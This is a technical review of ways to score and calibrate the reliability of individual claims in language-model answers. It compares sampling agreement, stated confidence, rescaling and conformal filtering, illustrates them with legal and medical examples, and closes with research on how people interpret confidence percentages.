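A false sentence gets −0.92 if its confidence is 0.6 and −2.30 if its confidence is 0.9, so more confident errors are penalised more heavily. The formula also favours honest scores. If a sentence has a chance *p* of being true, the expected reward for giving it a confidence of *c* is *p* log *c* + (1−*p*) log(1−*c*), which is highest when *c* equals *p*.

On biographies by Llama 3 8B, training reduced the calibration error of stated confidence from 25% to between 4% and 7%, compared with 30% for a sentence-level version of sampling agreement. When the models scored the same fixed texts, the trained scores had a rank correlation of 0.65 to 0.66 with factual correctness, against 0.64 for sampling and 0.11 for untrained stated confidence. Trained stated confidence was therefore about as good as sampling for deciding which sentences to check first, and much better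 for estimating how likely each one is to be true. It was also about 20 times faster. Combining the two methods raised the rank correlation by about 0.05, which suggests that they catch somewhat different errors.

Zhang and colleagues chose sentences over claims to avoid the splitting step, so a half-right sentence should get a score near 0.5.

*Think Through Uncertainty*, by Liu and Wang, trains a model to list separate claims with a confidence score for each. When they first rewarded true claims and accurate confidence together, the model became overconfident. As it learned to write more true claims, it could get a high reward by being confident about everything, and about 95% of its scores rose above 0.9.

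To solve this, they trained the two skills separately. First, they had another model correct the confidence scores in an answer without changing its claims, and trained the original model to prefer the corrected version. Then they rewarded the model for its claims, excluding the tokens that expressed confidence from that step. Each true claim added 0.4 to the reward and each false one subtracted 0.6, so adding a claim raised the expected reward only if it had more than a 60% chance of being true.

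The results for Llama 3.1 8B were mixed. Compared with scores based on the untrained model's token probabilities, AUROC rose from 0.54 to 0.67 on one set of general questions and from 0.59 to 0.67 on another, but fell from 0.69 to 0.68 on biographies. The share of true claims in the biographies rose from 46% to 66%. A reader of those biographies would benefit mainly from the model writing fewer false claims, since the scores were no better at identifying the ones that remained.

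### Five models compared

Results from separate studies are hard to compare because the questions, models and labels all differ. Bouchard and colleagues at CVS Health tested several of the text-only methods on the same answers from five models: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Maverick. Each model wrote 500 biographies and answered 400 requests for facts about chemical elements, scientific laws, nerves and mountains, then responded to every prompt ten more times. Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled the claims using Wikipedia.

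The ranges below run from the worst to the best of the five models:

| Method | AUROC, biographies | AUROC, science and geography | ECE, both sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling agreement | 0.72–0.79 | 0.67–0.72 | 0.10–0.17 |
| Graph-based (best measure; ECE for closeness) | 0.73–0.80 | 0.66–0.72 | 0.09–0.21 |
| Question-based (best version; ECE for non-contradiction) | 0.62–0.65 | 0.56–0.59 | 0.17–0.29 |
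| Stated confidence | 0.59–0.69 | 0.58–0.65 | 0.06–0.28 |
| Sampling agreement for whole sentences | 0.65–0.72 | 0.56–0.67 | 0.13–0.22 |

The best method for scoring claims had an AUROC between 0.67 and 0.80, depending on the model and the questions. Plain sampling agreement was the best method or within 0.01 of it in every test, so using the graph barely improved AUROC. Whole sentences were harder to score than individual claims.

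Few of the methods had an ECE below 0.1, and some of the graph measures were very poorly calibrated. PageRank, which measures how often a random walk through the graph visits a claim, had an AUROC of 0.77 but an ECE of 0.71 on Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographies. The visit frequencies add up to 1 across the graph, so every claim gets a tiny score. The scores are useful for ranking claims but can't be read as probabilities without recalibration.

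Stated confidence did poorly here but very well in Meyer and colleagues' audit. The audit used newer models, short answers, a finer scale and only three samples for comparison, and any of these could explain the difference. Its trivia questions also differ from claims taken from a biography, where the model has already made the claim in a longer text. The evidence doesn't show which method would work better on a long answer from a current model.

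The methods also differ greatly in cost. For an answer with 25 claims, the extra model calls are roughly:

| Method | Access needed | Extra calls, including splitting |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling agreement, ten samples | Text | 11 |
| Graph-based, ten samples | Text | 31 |
| Question-based, six replies per claim | Text | 176 |
| Stated confidence, one request per claim | Text | 26 |
| Claim-conditioned probability | Token probabilities | 1 |
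| Probe for entities | Weights | 0 |
| Trained confidence for sentences | Weights, for training | 0 |

Sampling agreement also needs about 250 NLI comparisons per answer. These took around 20 seconds on a single graphics processor, and the graph-based method took around a minute. Sampling fewer answers would avoid much of this computation. Going from one sampled answer to three raised the AUROC by 0.05 to 0.07, but going beyond five usually added less than 0.01. With five samples, sampling agreement needs six extra calls.

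Bouchard and colleagues also report that a cut-off chosen on one set of questions works well on the other. They measure this with F1, which combines the share of accepted claims that are true with the share of true claims that are accepted. F1 barely tests whether a cut-off works. Because 73% of Llama 4's science and geography claims were true, accepting every claim would have scored about 0.85, and the best cut-off chosen on that set scored 0.84.

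### What an AUROC of 0.75 means for someone choosing what to check

With an AUROC of 0.75, a true claim scores above a false one in three out of four random pairs. Suppose a clinical note makes 29 claims and one of them is false. On average, a quarter of the 28 true claims, or seven, will score below the false one. A doctor who checks from the lowest score upwards would reach the false claim on about the eighth check, or about the fourth if the AUROC were 0.90. Without scores, it would take 15 checks on average.

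But the doctor doesn't know that there is exactly one false claim, so they can't tell when to stop checking. If the scores of true and false claims follow bell curves of equal width, the doctor would have to check about three quarters of the note for a 95% chance of reaching the false claim. Even at 0.90, they would have to check more than 40%. Scores of this quality are much more useful for deciding which claims to check first than for deciding which to skip.

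A system can also drop low-scoring claims automatically and rewrite the answer from the rest. When Bouchard and colleagues dropped the lower-scoring half of the claims in Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographies, the share of true claims rose from 0.72 to about 0.90. For every 100 claims, 72 of them true, this keeps about 45 true claims and 5 false ones. It removes about 23 false claims, but also about 27 true ones, which is more than a third of the correct information.

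Whether that is a good bargain depends on the stakes. The next table applies the costs from the lawyer's decision rule to these 100 claims. Using a true claim is worth 5, a check costs 1 and always gives the right answer, and using a false claim costs *L*:

| Policy | Total, *L* = 5 | Total, *L* = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 220 | −200 |
| Drop the lower half, accept the rest | 200 | 125 |
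| Check the lower half, accept the rest | 285 | 210 |
| Check everything | 260 | 260 |

In both columns, dropping the lower half is worse than checking it. At *L* = 5, using the scores to skip checks on the upper half gives the best total. At *L* = 20, checking everything is better, because only 90% of the upper half is true and the cut-off for accepting a claim unchecked is 95%. Filtering out low-scoring claims makes most sense when nobody will check any of the claims.

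Bouchard and colleagues warn that filtering can also mislead readers, because a filtered answer looks more confident while still containing errors and no longer shows which claims were in doubt. Their software therefore keeps the original answer and reports the score of every claim, including those it filtered out.

### Ranking claims within one answer

The doctor's eight checks depend on the assumption, which may be too generous, that an AUROC measured over a whole set of questions also holds within a single note. That AUROC mostly compares claims from different answers, but the doctor needs the claims within one note to be ranked correctly.

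Suppose a model answers an easy question and a hard one, making ten claims in each answer. All ten claims in the easy answer are true and score 0.9. In the hard answer, five claims are true and five are false, and all ten score 0.6. Pooling the claims gives an AUROC of 0.83, because most of the true claims come from the easy answer. Within the hard answer, the AUROC is 0.5, so the reader can't use the scores to find the five errors.

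In *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026) measured this difference in more than 50 models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro. They avoided labelling errors by choosing tasks with a single correct long answer that a program can compute, such as multiplying matrices, predicting the output of code or finding the complement of a DNA strand. They treated each number or letter as a separate item. Within single answers, the AUROC for many models was between 0.45 and 0.7. Scores worked better for whole lines, such as a row of a matrix.

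These figures may not carry over to prose, because an entry in a matrix is not much like a claim in a memo. They do show that a method can do well when results are pooled across answers but poorly within a single answer. The AUROCs in the comparison of five models don't separate these two kinds of performance.

Amit and colleagues also compared models with and without training in step-by-step reasoning. Reasoning, which most leading models now use, made the answers much more accurate but lowered the AUROC by 23% on average. A reasoning model may have settled on its answer before writing it out, which would give right and wrong items alike high token probabilities. In this study, token probabilities also beat stated confidence for both calibration and ranking, though one might expect the opposite from the high scores in the trivia audit.

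### Biographies, law and medicine

Researchers favour biographies because Wikipedia makes them easy to check. The science and geography questions in the comparison of five models also came from Wikipedia, and Bouchard and colleagues chose the subjects with the longest articles. Professionals often ask about less familiar subjects. *SpanUQ* (2026), which scores short stretches of text in five kinds of answers, includes biographies of people at different levels of fame. The models hallucinated roughly three times as often about the least-known group. Scores might be most useful for subjects like these, but good results on famous ones can't establish that.

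Tests in medicine and law are scarce. The best medical evidence is Obeso and colleagues' test on HealthBench, where the probes did as well as on general questions but semantic entropy's score fell from 0.71 to 0.60. If other sampling methods lose as much, a hospital that can see only a chatbot's text would get much less reliable scores than the biography tests suggest. In the comparison of five models, the topic closest to medicine is a set of 100 nerves, which covers anatomy rather than patient care.

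In law, Obeso and colleagues included prompts about landmark court cases, one of four kinds of prompt in the set they added, but these cases are better known than much of what a lawyer looks up. *Breaking Bureaucracy* (2026) applies two token-probability scores to legal documents. In one task, a model reads 123 contracts and decides whether each one entails, contradicts or doesn't mention each of 17 statements. In another, it judges whether statements in wills are valid under the law of Idaho or Tennessee. Both tasks are close to real legal work, but each item calls for a single verdict, so they don't test whether a score can pick out the one false claim in a memo whose other claims are true.

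Most of the models in these tests are also a generation or more behind those now in use, and newer models make fewer errors. A lower error rate changes how useful a given AUROC is. Suppose 1% of claims are false, the AUROC is 0.75, and the scores follow the same bell curves as before. Someone who checks the lowest-scoring tenth of claims would find one false claim in about 27 checks. That is nearly four times the rate from checking at random, but about 63% of the false claims would go unchecked.

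Commercial legal tools also differ from the systems in most of these tests in that they search for documents before answering. If a tool retrieves the same opinion and misreads it the same way every time, the misdescribed holding will appear in every new answer and get a sampling agreement of 1.

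## Whether a claim's score can be read as a chance of error

A lawyer can read a calibrated score of 0.85 as a 15% chance that the claim is false, as Abbasli and colleagues describe, but few raw scores in benchmark tests are close to calibrated. Developers can adjust the scores to match how often claims that people have already checked were correct, or delete low-scoring claims until few of the remaining answers contain an error. Both approaches can work well on average, but they have trouble with falsehoods that a model repeats with complete confidence, and neither gives much assurance about a single patient or court filing.

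### Rescaling the scores

The two standard adjustments are temperature scaling and Platt scaling. Each starts from the log-odds of a score *s*, which are *z* = log(*s*/(1−*s*)), and then applies σ, the function that turns log-odds back into a number between 0 and 1:

$$\text{temperature: } s'=\sigma\!\left(\frac{z}{T}\right)\qquad\qquad \text{Platt: } s'=\sigma(az+b)$$

A developer picks the value of *T*, or of *a* and *b*, that makes the adjusted scores best fit a set of claims already known to be true or false. A *T* above 1 moves scores closer to 0.5, which is the usual remedy for overconfidence. When *T* is 2, the adjusted odds are the square root of the original odds. A score of 0.98, which is odds of 49 to 1, becomes odds of 7 to 1, or 0.875.

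The four scores from the invented memo about *Marlow v. Tessaly Freight* would change as follows, with *T* = 2 for temperature scaling and *a* = *b* = 0.5 for Platt scaling:

| Claim | Original | Temperature | Platt |
|---|---|---|---|
| The case exists | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| Court and year | 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Holding | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.74 |
| Quotation | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.67 |

When a false claim costs 20 times as much as a check, the lawyer should accept a claim unchecked only if its score is above 0.95. Two of the original scores are above that threshold but none of the adjusted ones are, so the lawyer would now check every claim in the memo, which is the right outcome if the original scores were overconfident.

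Temperature scaling never changes a score of 0.5. If 70% of the claims with that score are true, no value of *T* will correct the score, but Platt scaling can, because *b* shifts all the log-odds up or down.

As long as *T* and *a* are positive, the adjustment keeps the scores in the same order, so the AUROC stays the same and a lawyer with time for only one check would pick the quotation either way. In Abbasli and colleagues' results for GPT-4o on trivia questions, the AUROC is 0.765 before scaling and after either kind of scaling. For Llama 3.1, it moves from 0.532 to 0.505 and 0.495. Scaling the word probabilities before combining them could cause that change, but adjusting only the final scores in this way could not.

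The Llama figures also show that well-calibrated scores can carry almost no information about which answers are right. Platt scaling reduced Llama's ECE to 0.013, among the lowest in the study. But its Brier score, the average squared difference between the score and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), was 0.249, and scoring every answer 0.5 would give 0.25. Its AUROC was 0.495, so the scores distinguished right answers from wrong ones about as well as chance. They were accurate only in reflecting that Llama was right about half the time.

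### Claim scores for accepting, rejecting or verifying

Abbasli and colleagues' paper, from August 2026, makes the most direct case for giving users a calibrated score for each claim. Their system works in five steps:

1. The model answers the question, and can answer it several more times for comparison.
2. GPT-4o mini splits the first answer into claims of at most 15 words, replacing pronouns with names.
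3. A verifier assesses each claim. It can be a language model working alone or one that searches for evidence.
4. The system turns the assessment into a number and can mix it with sampling agreement.
5. It rescales the claim scores and, where it needs one score for the whole answer, takes their mean or minimum.

The formula for the fourth step is a weighted average:

$$\text{conf}(c)=\alpha\,\text{freq}(c)+(1-\alpha)\,\text{ver}(c)$$

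Here freq is the claim's sampling agreement, and ver is the result of self-verification. For closed models such as GPT-4o, ver is a confidence level stated in words, which the system converts to a number. For open models, it is the average probability of the claim's words. The weight α runs from 0 to 1. If α is 0.3, six of ten new memos contain the quotation from *Marlow*, and the verifier rates it "high" (0.7), then the quotation scores 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.67.

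The conversion from words to numbers is coarse at the top of the scale, where a lawyer most needs precision. "High" becomes 0.7 and "very high" becomes 1.0, with no value in between.

Abbasli and colleagues tested six models and report results of the claim-level method for five of them. Four of those five allow a comparison on TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions, with a plain baseline (the probability of the answer's words) and with temperature scaling of that baseline:

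| Model | ECE, claim-level method | ECE, plain baseline | ECE, temperature scaling | AUROC, claim-level method | AUROC, plain baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.006 | 0.090 | 0.096 | 0.623 | 0.765 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.126 | 0.310 | 0.044 | 0.621 | 0.547 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.123 | 0.044 | 0.042 | 0.619 | 0.621 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.200 | 0.046 | 0.045 | 0.549 | 0.532 |

The paper's strongest result is for GPT-4o, where the claim-level method's ECE was about a fifteenth of temperature scaling's. This is the only one of the four results in which the method was better calibrated than temperature scaling. For Llama and Mistral, its calibration was worse than with no adjustment.

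Even the GPT-4o result is less useful than it looks. A right answer scored above a wrong one in 62% of pairs, compared with 77% for the plain baseline, so a user deciding what to check first would do better with the baseline. The Brier score, which reflects ranking as well as calibration, was also worse, at 0.208 against 0.163. The best α for GPT-4o was 1, which removes self-verification from the formula and leaves only sampling agreement.

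The best weight ranged from 0.3 for Mistral to 1 for GPT-4o. A hospital that tuned the formula for one model would have to retune it after switching to another.

The larger problem is that trivia questions barely test the idea. The argument for claim scores is that one answer can contain both true and false claims, but a trivia question has one right answer. The extractor finds three to five claims in a typical response, but many of them probably restate or depend on the same fact. The paper describes no truth labels for individual claims, and TriviaQA supplies only a correct answer to each question. The ECE of 0.006 is therefore weak evidence that a claim with a score of 0.9 in a legal memo would be true 90% of the time. All the models also date from January 2025 or earlier.

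### A puzzling result on misconceptions

Abbasli and colleagues ran the same comparison on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions designed to draw out common misconceptions. GPT-4o's ECE with the claim-level method rose to 0.412, compared with 0.118 for temperature scaling. They attribute this to a "consensus failure", in which a model's answers all make the same wrong claim and the score reflects the model's mistaken confidence.

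The paper's own figures suggest otherwise. For GPT-4o on TruthfulQA, α was 0, so agreement between answers played no part in the score. The area under the risk–coverage curve, which is the average error rate among accepted answers as the cut-off goes from strict to lenient, was 0.002. Half of the questions, about 408, were used for testing. An area of 0.002 with an AUROC of 0.370 is roughly what one would get if only one of those 408 answers counted as wrong. If nearly every answer was right, an ECE of 0.412 means that the scores were much too low, averaging around 0.59.

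It seems more likely that the grading let wrong answers through. The figures for Llama 3.1 and Mistral also fit about one wrong answer each, and small models don't do that well on these questions. In *Rethinking Hallucinations* (Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi, 2026), the six open models in the main results got between 20% and 39% right on a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA. Llama 3 8B, which is closely related to one of Abbasli and colleagues' models, got 39%.

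So this result can't show how badly claim scores handle misconceptions or which method handles them better. The paper recommends active checking for such questions, but studies of errors that models make consistently provide better evidence for that advice.

### Errors that a model makes every time

Sampling agreement gives a high score to any falsehood that a model repeats consistently. Stated confidence is usually high for such falsehoods too, because the same model produces it.

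In a medical example from Ganesh and colleagues, a question mentions a test for Lyme disease and asks how to treat a woman who is 28 weeks pregnant and has fever and joint pain. Llama 3 8B picked different drugs when the researchers shuffled the answer options. The instruction-tuned version chose tetracycline every time, which has known risks in pregnancy, unlike amoxicillin, another of the options. Sampling would flag the first model's answer as doubtful and give the second model's answer a score of 1.

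Ganesh and colleagues then tested whether four common detection scores, including word probabilities and a version of sampling agreement, distinguish right answers from wrong ones. For each of 16 models, they averaged the scores of right answers and of wrong answers, then checked whether the two averages differed reliably across models. On TruthfulQA, none of the four scores showed a reliable difference between right and wrong answers, but all four did between answers that stayed the same under rewording and answers that changed. Across three question sets, the scores passed 11 of 12 tests for consistency but only 6 of 12 for correctness. The models are old and, as Ganesh and colleagues acknowledge, averaging hides some of the scores' ability to separate individual answers, but the gap between consistency and correctness is what one would expect from scores computed without outside facts.

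How common such errors are depends heavily on how developers train the model after pretraining. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, put 22,267 factual questions to five open models, each before and after that training. They counted answers to which the model gave an average word probability of at least 0.95. The counts imply the following error rates among these near-certain answers:

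| Model | Wrong before further training | Wrong after |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 4% | 25% |
| Qwen3 8B | 3% | 26% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3% | 11% |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 3% | 11% |
| Qwen3 14B | 4% | 23% |

Before the training, a reader could have treated a score of 0.95 or more as roughly the chance that the answer was correct. Afterwards, between one in ten and one in four answers with such scores were wrong. Part of the change comes from the chat format people use with the trained models, but when Huang and colleagues removed that format for three of the models, wrong answers with near-certain scores were still 4 to 14 times as common as before training.

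If answers scored as near-certain are right 75% of the time, temperature scaling can correct their average score by lowering it to about 0.75. But it would lower the scores of right and wrong answers alike, so the reader would have to check them all.

Asking again would not help much either. Huang and colleagues repeated the questions behind the near-certain errors ten times with some randomness in the wording, and 68% of the errors came back as the same false answer. The AUROC of semantic entropy fell from 0.78 before training to 0.51, near chance, after it. Sampling methods did much better on biographies written by larger commercial models, so the near-total failure may be peculiar to small models (these had 7 to 14 billion parameters) or to short questions.

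Models sometimes give confident wrong answers to questions they can answer correctly. Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *HACK*, selected questions that a model answered correctly and consistently when asked directly, then changed the prompt in ways that shouldn't affect the answer. Some of the answers became false, and 9% to 43% of those false answers had high certainty, depending on the model and setting. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) had found the same kind of error earlier that year in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*. Rephrasing the question will catch some of these errors, since the model can give the right answer, but the high-certainty errors in *HACK* persisted across prompts more than other hallucinations did.

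### What cross-examination and outside evidence add

Several methods are designed to expose errors that a model makes consistently. In cross-examination, a second model asks the first one follow-up questions about its claim and looks for contradictions. For the *Marlow* memo, it might ask who the judges were, what the lower court had decided and what cargo arrived late. If the first model invented the case, its answers may contradict each other. Abbasli and colleagues tested a version that takes five rounds, with two model calls per round.

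This depends on the error being isolated. A misconception that is common in the training text usually comes with false supporting details that are equally common, so the follow-up answers may agree with it. On TruthfulQA, cross-examination had an ECE of 0.112 for GPT-4o and 0.997 for Mistral, but the doubts about the grading apply here too.

Another option is to reword the question and also put it to different models. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025), a survey, describes a method called SAC3 that does both to catch errors that one model repeats. It should help when the models learned different things, but two models trained on much the same web pages may share the same misconception.

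Simple precautions within one model achieve less. Huang and colleagues tried five, including a warning in the prompt, a request that the model correct itself and a vote among repeated answers. None removed more than about 8% of the near-certain errors while keeping at least 97% of the right answers, and asking the model to correct itself turned some right answers into wrong ones. Changing the training worked better. Limiting how far preference training could widen the gap between a favoured answer and its alternatives cut Mistral 7B's near-certain errors by up to 35% compared with the standard method.

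Retrieval brings in facts the model doesn't have, so a score based on whether a retrieved court opinion supports a claim can be low even when the model is certain. In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared scores from language models with scores from small NLI models that check each claim against a reference text. On biographies, the score from an NLI model that read the whole reference matched or beat the language models' confidence, with less than a hundredth of the computation. On mathematics problems, a filter kept more of the true claims when a language model was given the reference.

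Those tests, however, supplied a reference sufficient to answer each question, whereas real tools have to find one. Ganesh and colleagues added a Wikipedia search to their models, which reduced errors overall. But many questions that had always gotten the same wrong answer now got different answers depending on the wording, because different wordings retrieved different documents. This partly helps a scoring system, since checking agreement across samples can detect errors that vary, but a clinician who asks only once may still get a wrong answer.

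### Deleting claims to meet an error target

*Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) sets the cut-off for its claim filter by adapting conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns any model's scores into statements with a known error rate.

The method needs a calibration set of answers in which people have labelled every claim true or false. Each calibration answer gets its own cut-off, the lowest one that leaves only true claims. Suppose an answer has true claims at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 and a false one at 0.7. Its cut-off is just above 0.7, which removes the false claim and also the true one at 0.6.

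With 99 calibration answers and a target of at most 10% of answers containing an error, one sorts the 99 cut-offs from smallest to largest and takes the 90th. The system then deletes every claim in a new answer that scores below it. In general, for *n* calibration answers and an error target of α (unrelated to the weight in Abbasli and colleagues' formula), the position in the list is:

$$k=\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$$

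The brackets mean rounding up, so here *k* is 100 × 0.9 = 90.

The proof uses the new answer's own lowest safe cut-off, which is unknown. If the new answer is like a random draw from the same source as the other 99, its cut-off is equally likely to take any of the 100 positions when all the cut-offs are sorted from lowest to highest. It therefore has a 90 in 100 chance of falling at or below the 90th-lowest calibration cut-off, and whenever it does, the filter leaves only true claims. Mohri and Hashimoto also show that if no two cut-offs are equal, the rate of error-free answers exceeds the target by at most 1/(*n*+1), so here it lies between 90% and 91%.

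This argument doesn't require the scores to be calibrated. The guarantee would hold even with random scores, but the filter would have to delete nearly everything because false claims would often have high scores.

The guarantee also differs from a calibrated claim score because it gives the chance that an entire filtered answer is free of false claims. Suppose each filtered answer keeps ten claims, and one answer in ten has a single false claim. Then 90% of the answers have no false claims, and 99% of the remaining claims are true. But a reader of one answer still can't tell whether it contains a false claim, or which claim is false if it does.

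### How much text survives

Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4 with 50 questions of each of three kinds, labelling the claims themselves. They scored claims by sampling agreement with five further answers. Approximate results were:

| Type of answer | Answers with no false claim, unfiltered | After filtering | Claims kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 25% | 80% | One half |
| Questions from Google searches | 75% | 90% | Three quarters |
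| Mathematics problems | 75% | 90% | Nine tenths |

The filtered biographies are shorter and vaguer but still useful. One long paragraph about a Romanian political activist shrank to a few facts, including where he came from and the years of his birth and death.

Mohri and Hashimoto counted subjective statements as true when labelling claims, which favoured the method. This matters for legal work because "The holding supports our client" might well count as true, and then the guarantee would not protect the lawyer against a bad reading of the case.

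The filter removed far more claims from medical answers. Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024), in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, applied it to GPT-3.5's answers to several thousand medical questions. At a 10% error target, it kept 24% of the claims on average. They then trained a weighted combination of four scores to keep as many claims as possible, which raised the average to 39%.

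Cherian and colleagues give the example of an answer about how often people need a shingles vaccine. Meeting the 90% level required deleting almost all of it, so they also developed a version that lowers the promised level for each question until about 70% of the claims should remain. For the vaccine answer, the level fell to 63% and nearly all the text stayed. Across questions, the promised levels ranged from about 50% to 85% and matched the actual rates well. However, GPT-3.5 labeled which claims were true by comparing them with reference answers, many of which a language model had also written.

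A level of 63% leaves a 37% chance that the text contains at least one unsupported claim. This number is accurate, but it is again a single confidence score for the whole answer.

On biographies written by GPT-3.5, the scores were so poor that Cherian and colleagues relaxed the target to allow up to three false claims per answer. They suggest that this could suit a request for holiday ideas, but a court would not accept it in a brief.

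Errors that a model repeats every time are especially damaging to this method. Suppose the score is sampling agreement and 15 of the 99 calibration answers contain a false claim that appears in every sample. Those claims score 1, so no cut-off up to 1 removes them. Only 84 answers then have a usable cut-off, fewer than the 90 the method needs, so the filter can meet its target only by deleting every claim in every answer.

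Researchers have since looked for ways to keep more text. In *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses*, Noh, Lee and colleagues (2026) combine several language models' scores for each claim, then multiply the combined scores one claim at a time, starting with the most certain. For the *Marlow* memo, the running product is 0.98, 0.95, 0.71 and 0.43, so a cut-off of 0.9 would keep the first two claims. The guarantee holds even though the claims aren't independent, because the calibration step sets the cut-off. Noh, Lee and colleagues report keeping substantially more true claims than earlier methods at the same target.

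*Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) draws whole answers from among those whose claims score highly, instead of generating an answer and then deleting claims from it. This gave more useful answers than deletion, especially where claims depend on one another, as the steps of an argument do.

All of these methods count only the false claims that remain, so a filter can still meet its target after deleting a correct warning. One such warning appears in an example from Noh and colleagues, where an answer comparing two drugs says that the sedative alprazolam is more likely to cause dependence than the antidepressant amitriptyline.

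### An average over cases

The 90% is an average over many new answers, each with its own calibration set. A hospital would calibrate once and then use the same cut-off for months, so its rate could be above or below 90%. When Mohri and Hashimoto split their 50 answers at random 1,000 times, the average rate was on target, but the standard deviation across splits was about 9 percentage points. With 99 calibration answers, standard theory implies that the true rate for one cut-off would usually lie between 84% and 95%. Labelling more answers narrows that range.

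The rate can also differ between types of question, and more labels of the same kind won't fix this. Suppose 90% of a law firm's questions concern contracts and 10% concern shipping. If 94% of the contract answers and 54% of the shipping answers were free of errors, the firm would meet its 90% target exactly, but the relevant rate for the lawyer with the late cargo would be 54%.

Rubashevskii, Piatrashyn and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models*, found this in Mistral 7B's answers about inventions and landmarks. A single cut-off for both topics met the target overall, but the answers about inventions exceeded it and those about landmarks fell short. Cherian and colleagues found a similar pattern in biographies. The filter was less reliable for people whose Wikipedia pages get few visitors, who are also the people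 a model is most likely to get wrong.

Cherian et al. and Noh et al. both cite proofs that a guarantee for each individual question is impossible without strong assumptions about the data. For example, if a question concerns a patient whose exact history matches no one in the calibration set, then without assumptions about how similar patients compare, the only safe policy is to delete every claim.

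The simplest way to get a guarantee for each group is to calibrate each one separately, as Noh and colleagues do, so that medication questions get a cut-off based only on other medication questions. Cherian and colleagues fit one rule that covers many groups, which kept more claims about popular subjects and fewer about obscure ones. Rubashevskii and colleagues trained a small network to predict from the question how strict the cut-off needs to be. This brought the rates for inventions and landmarks close to the target, but only the overall rate is guaranteed.

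Each group needs its own labelled answers, at least nine for a 10% error target and at least 99 for a 1% target. At those minimum sizes, the method uses the largest cut-off in the group, so one confident mistake can make the filter delete nearly everything. A firm with 20 practice areas and a 1% target would have to label 1,980 answers claim by claim. Even with separate groups, a patient with a rare combination of illnesses would be unlike most of their group.

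### When new cases differ from the old ones

The proof also assumes that new answers come from the same source as the calibration answers. Chen and colleagues tested a case where they don't, filtering answers from small open models with a cut-off based on 50 answers written by GPT-4. The share of error-free answers could fall below the target, especially when the target was high, and the shortfall was large for mathematics. With one model, Qwen3 4B, some of the scores based on entailment met the target, but using them deleted many more true claims. These scores behaved differently with other models.

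In another test, Chen and colleagues replaced 10%, 25% or 50% of the true claims in the new answers with plausible false ones. The share of error-free answers dropped sharply as the proportion rose. Adding the same proportion of false claims to the calibration set restored the guarantee but left many more answers with no text. A developer would also have to know that proportion in advance.

Empty answers count as error-free, which can make a filter look better than it is. If 40% of answers are empty and 10% contain a false claim, the filter meets a target of 90% error-free answers, even though one in six non-empty answers contains an error. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the share of non-empty answers and the error rate among them.

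Temperature and Platt scaling also depend on matching data, since the best *T* for one model or subject may be wrong for another. Both approaches also depend on who labelled the calibration claims. If an automatic checker labelled them, the 90% refers to that checker's verdicts. When a vendor replaces the model behind a legal or medical tool, the old cut-off has no guarantee until somebody labels a new set of answers.

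## Surveys and interviews on how people read confidence scores

A patient might misread a confidence score of 0.85 even when it is well calibrated. Researchers have only recently begun to ask people how they read such scores, mostly about a single score for a whole answer. People say they want to know when a chatbot is unsure, but they disagree about what a percentage measures. Surveys of how often people check answers seem to contradict each other, mainly because their questions differ.

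*When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence. It reports interviews with eight people, a survey of 1,000 and an experiment with 5,151, all conducted in the United States between March and June 2025. Four of the six authors did the work at Meta, which runs its own chatbot. A company deciding whether to display confidence scores has an interest in the results, though it isn't obvious which results it would prefer.

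### Four readings of one percentage

The interviewees were aged 16 to 29 and used AI at least weekly. Warren and colleagues showed them mock-ups of a chatbot answering questions about a drug's side effects, first with high confidence and then with low. Some mock-ups used the words "high" and "low", some used 85% and 30%, and others expressed confidence through the wording of the answer.

All eight wanted to know how confident the chatbot was, but they read the percentage in at least four ways:

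- the chance that the answer is right
- the share of the answer that is right
- how closely the answer follows its source
- a sign that the system has already checked the answer

The last interpretation came from a 23-year-old who said of a very confident answer, "you double-checked, you verified. So I wouldn't need to do that." Several people switched between interpretations during a single interview.

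Suppose an answer makes 20 claims and has a score of 85%. Someone who takes this as the chance that the whole answer is right will think it probably contains no errors. Someone who takes it as the share of claims that are right will expect three false ones. Someone who thinks the system has already checked the answer will see no reason to look for errors.

Scoring each claim separately should remove the confusion between the first two readings, because a single claim is either true or false. It wouldn't remove the other two readings. A lawyer who sees 0.85 beside a quotation could still assume that the system had looked it up. That would be correct if the score came from comparing the claim with a retrieved court opinion, but wrong if it came from sampling agreement, where the system only queries the same model again. Several interviewees asked for an explanation of what a score represents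 and how the system calculates it. Warren and colleagues recommend providing one but did not test whether it helps.

One interviewee, aged 17, came close to proposing claim-level confidence. He suggested putting the less certain parts of an answer in bold, with a note asking the reader to fact-check them. He also thought he could use a score to judge "how much research I should put in myself", much as the lawyer's decision rule does. But for a question about his own health, he wanted the score to be 100%, and an accurate score will rarely, if ever, be that high. Even the 85% that counted as high confidence in the mock-ups is below the 0.95 that the lawyer needed before accepting a claim unchecked.

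Most of the eight preferred percentages to labels because numbers seemed more exact. Many also wanted sources, ideally with the relevant passage shown next to the statement it supports. They admitted they might not open a link when in a hurry, and some had followed links to pages that did not exist.

### Wanting a score and asking for one

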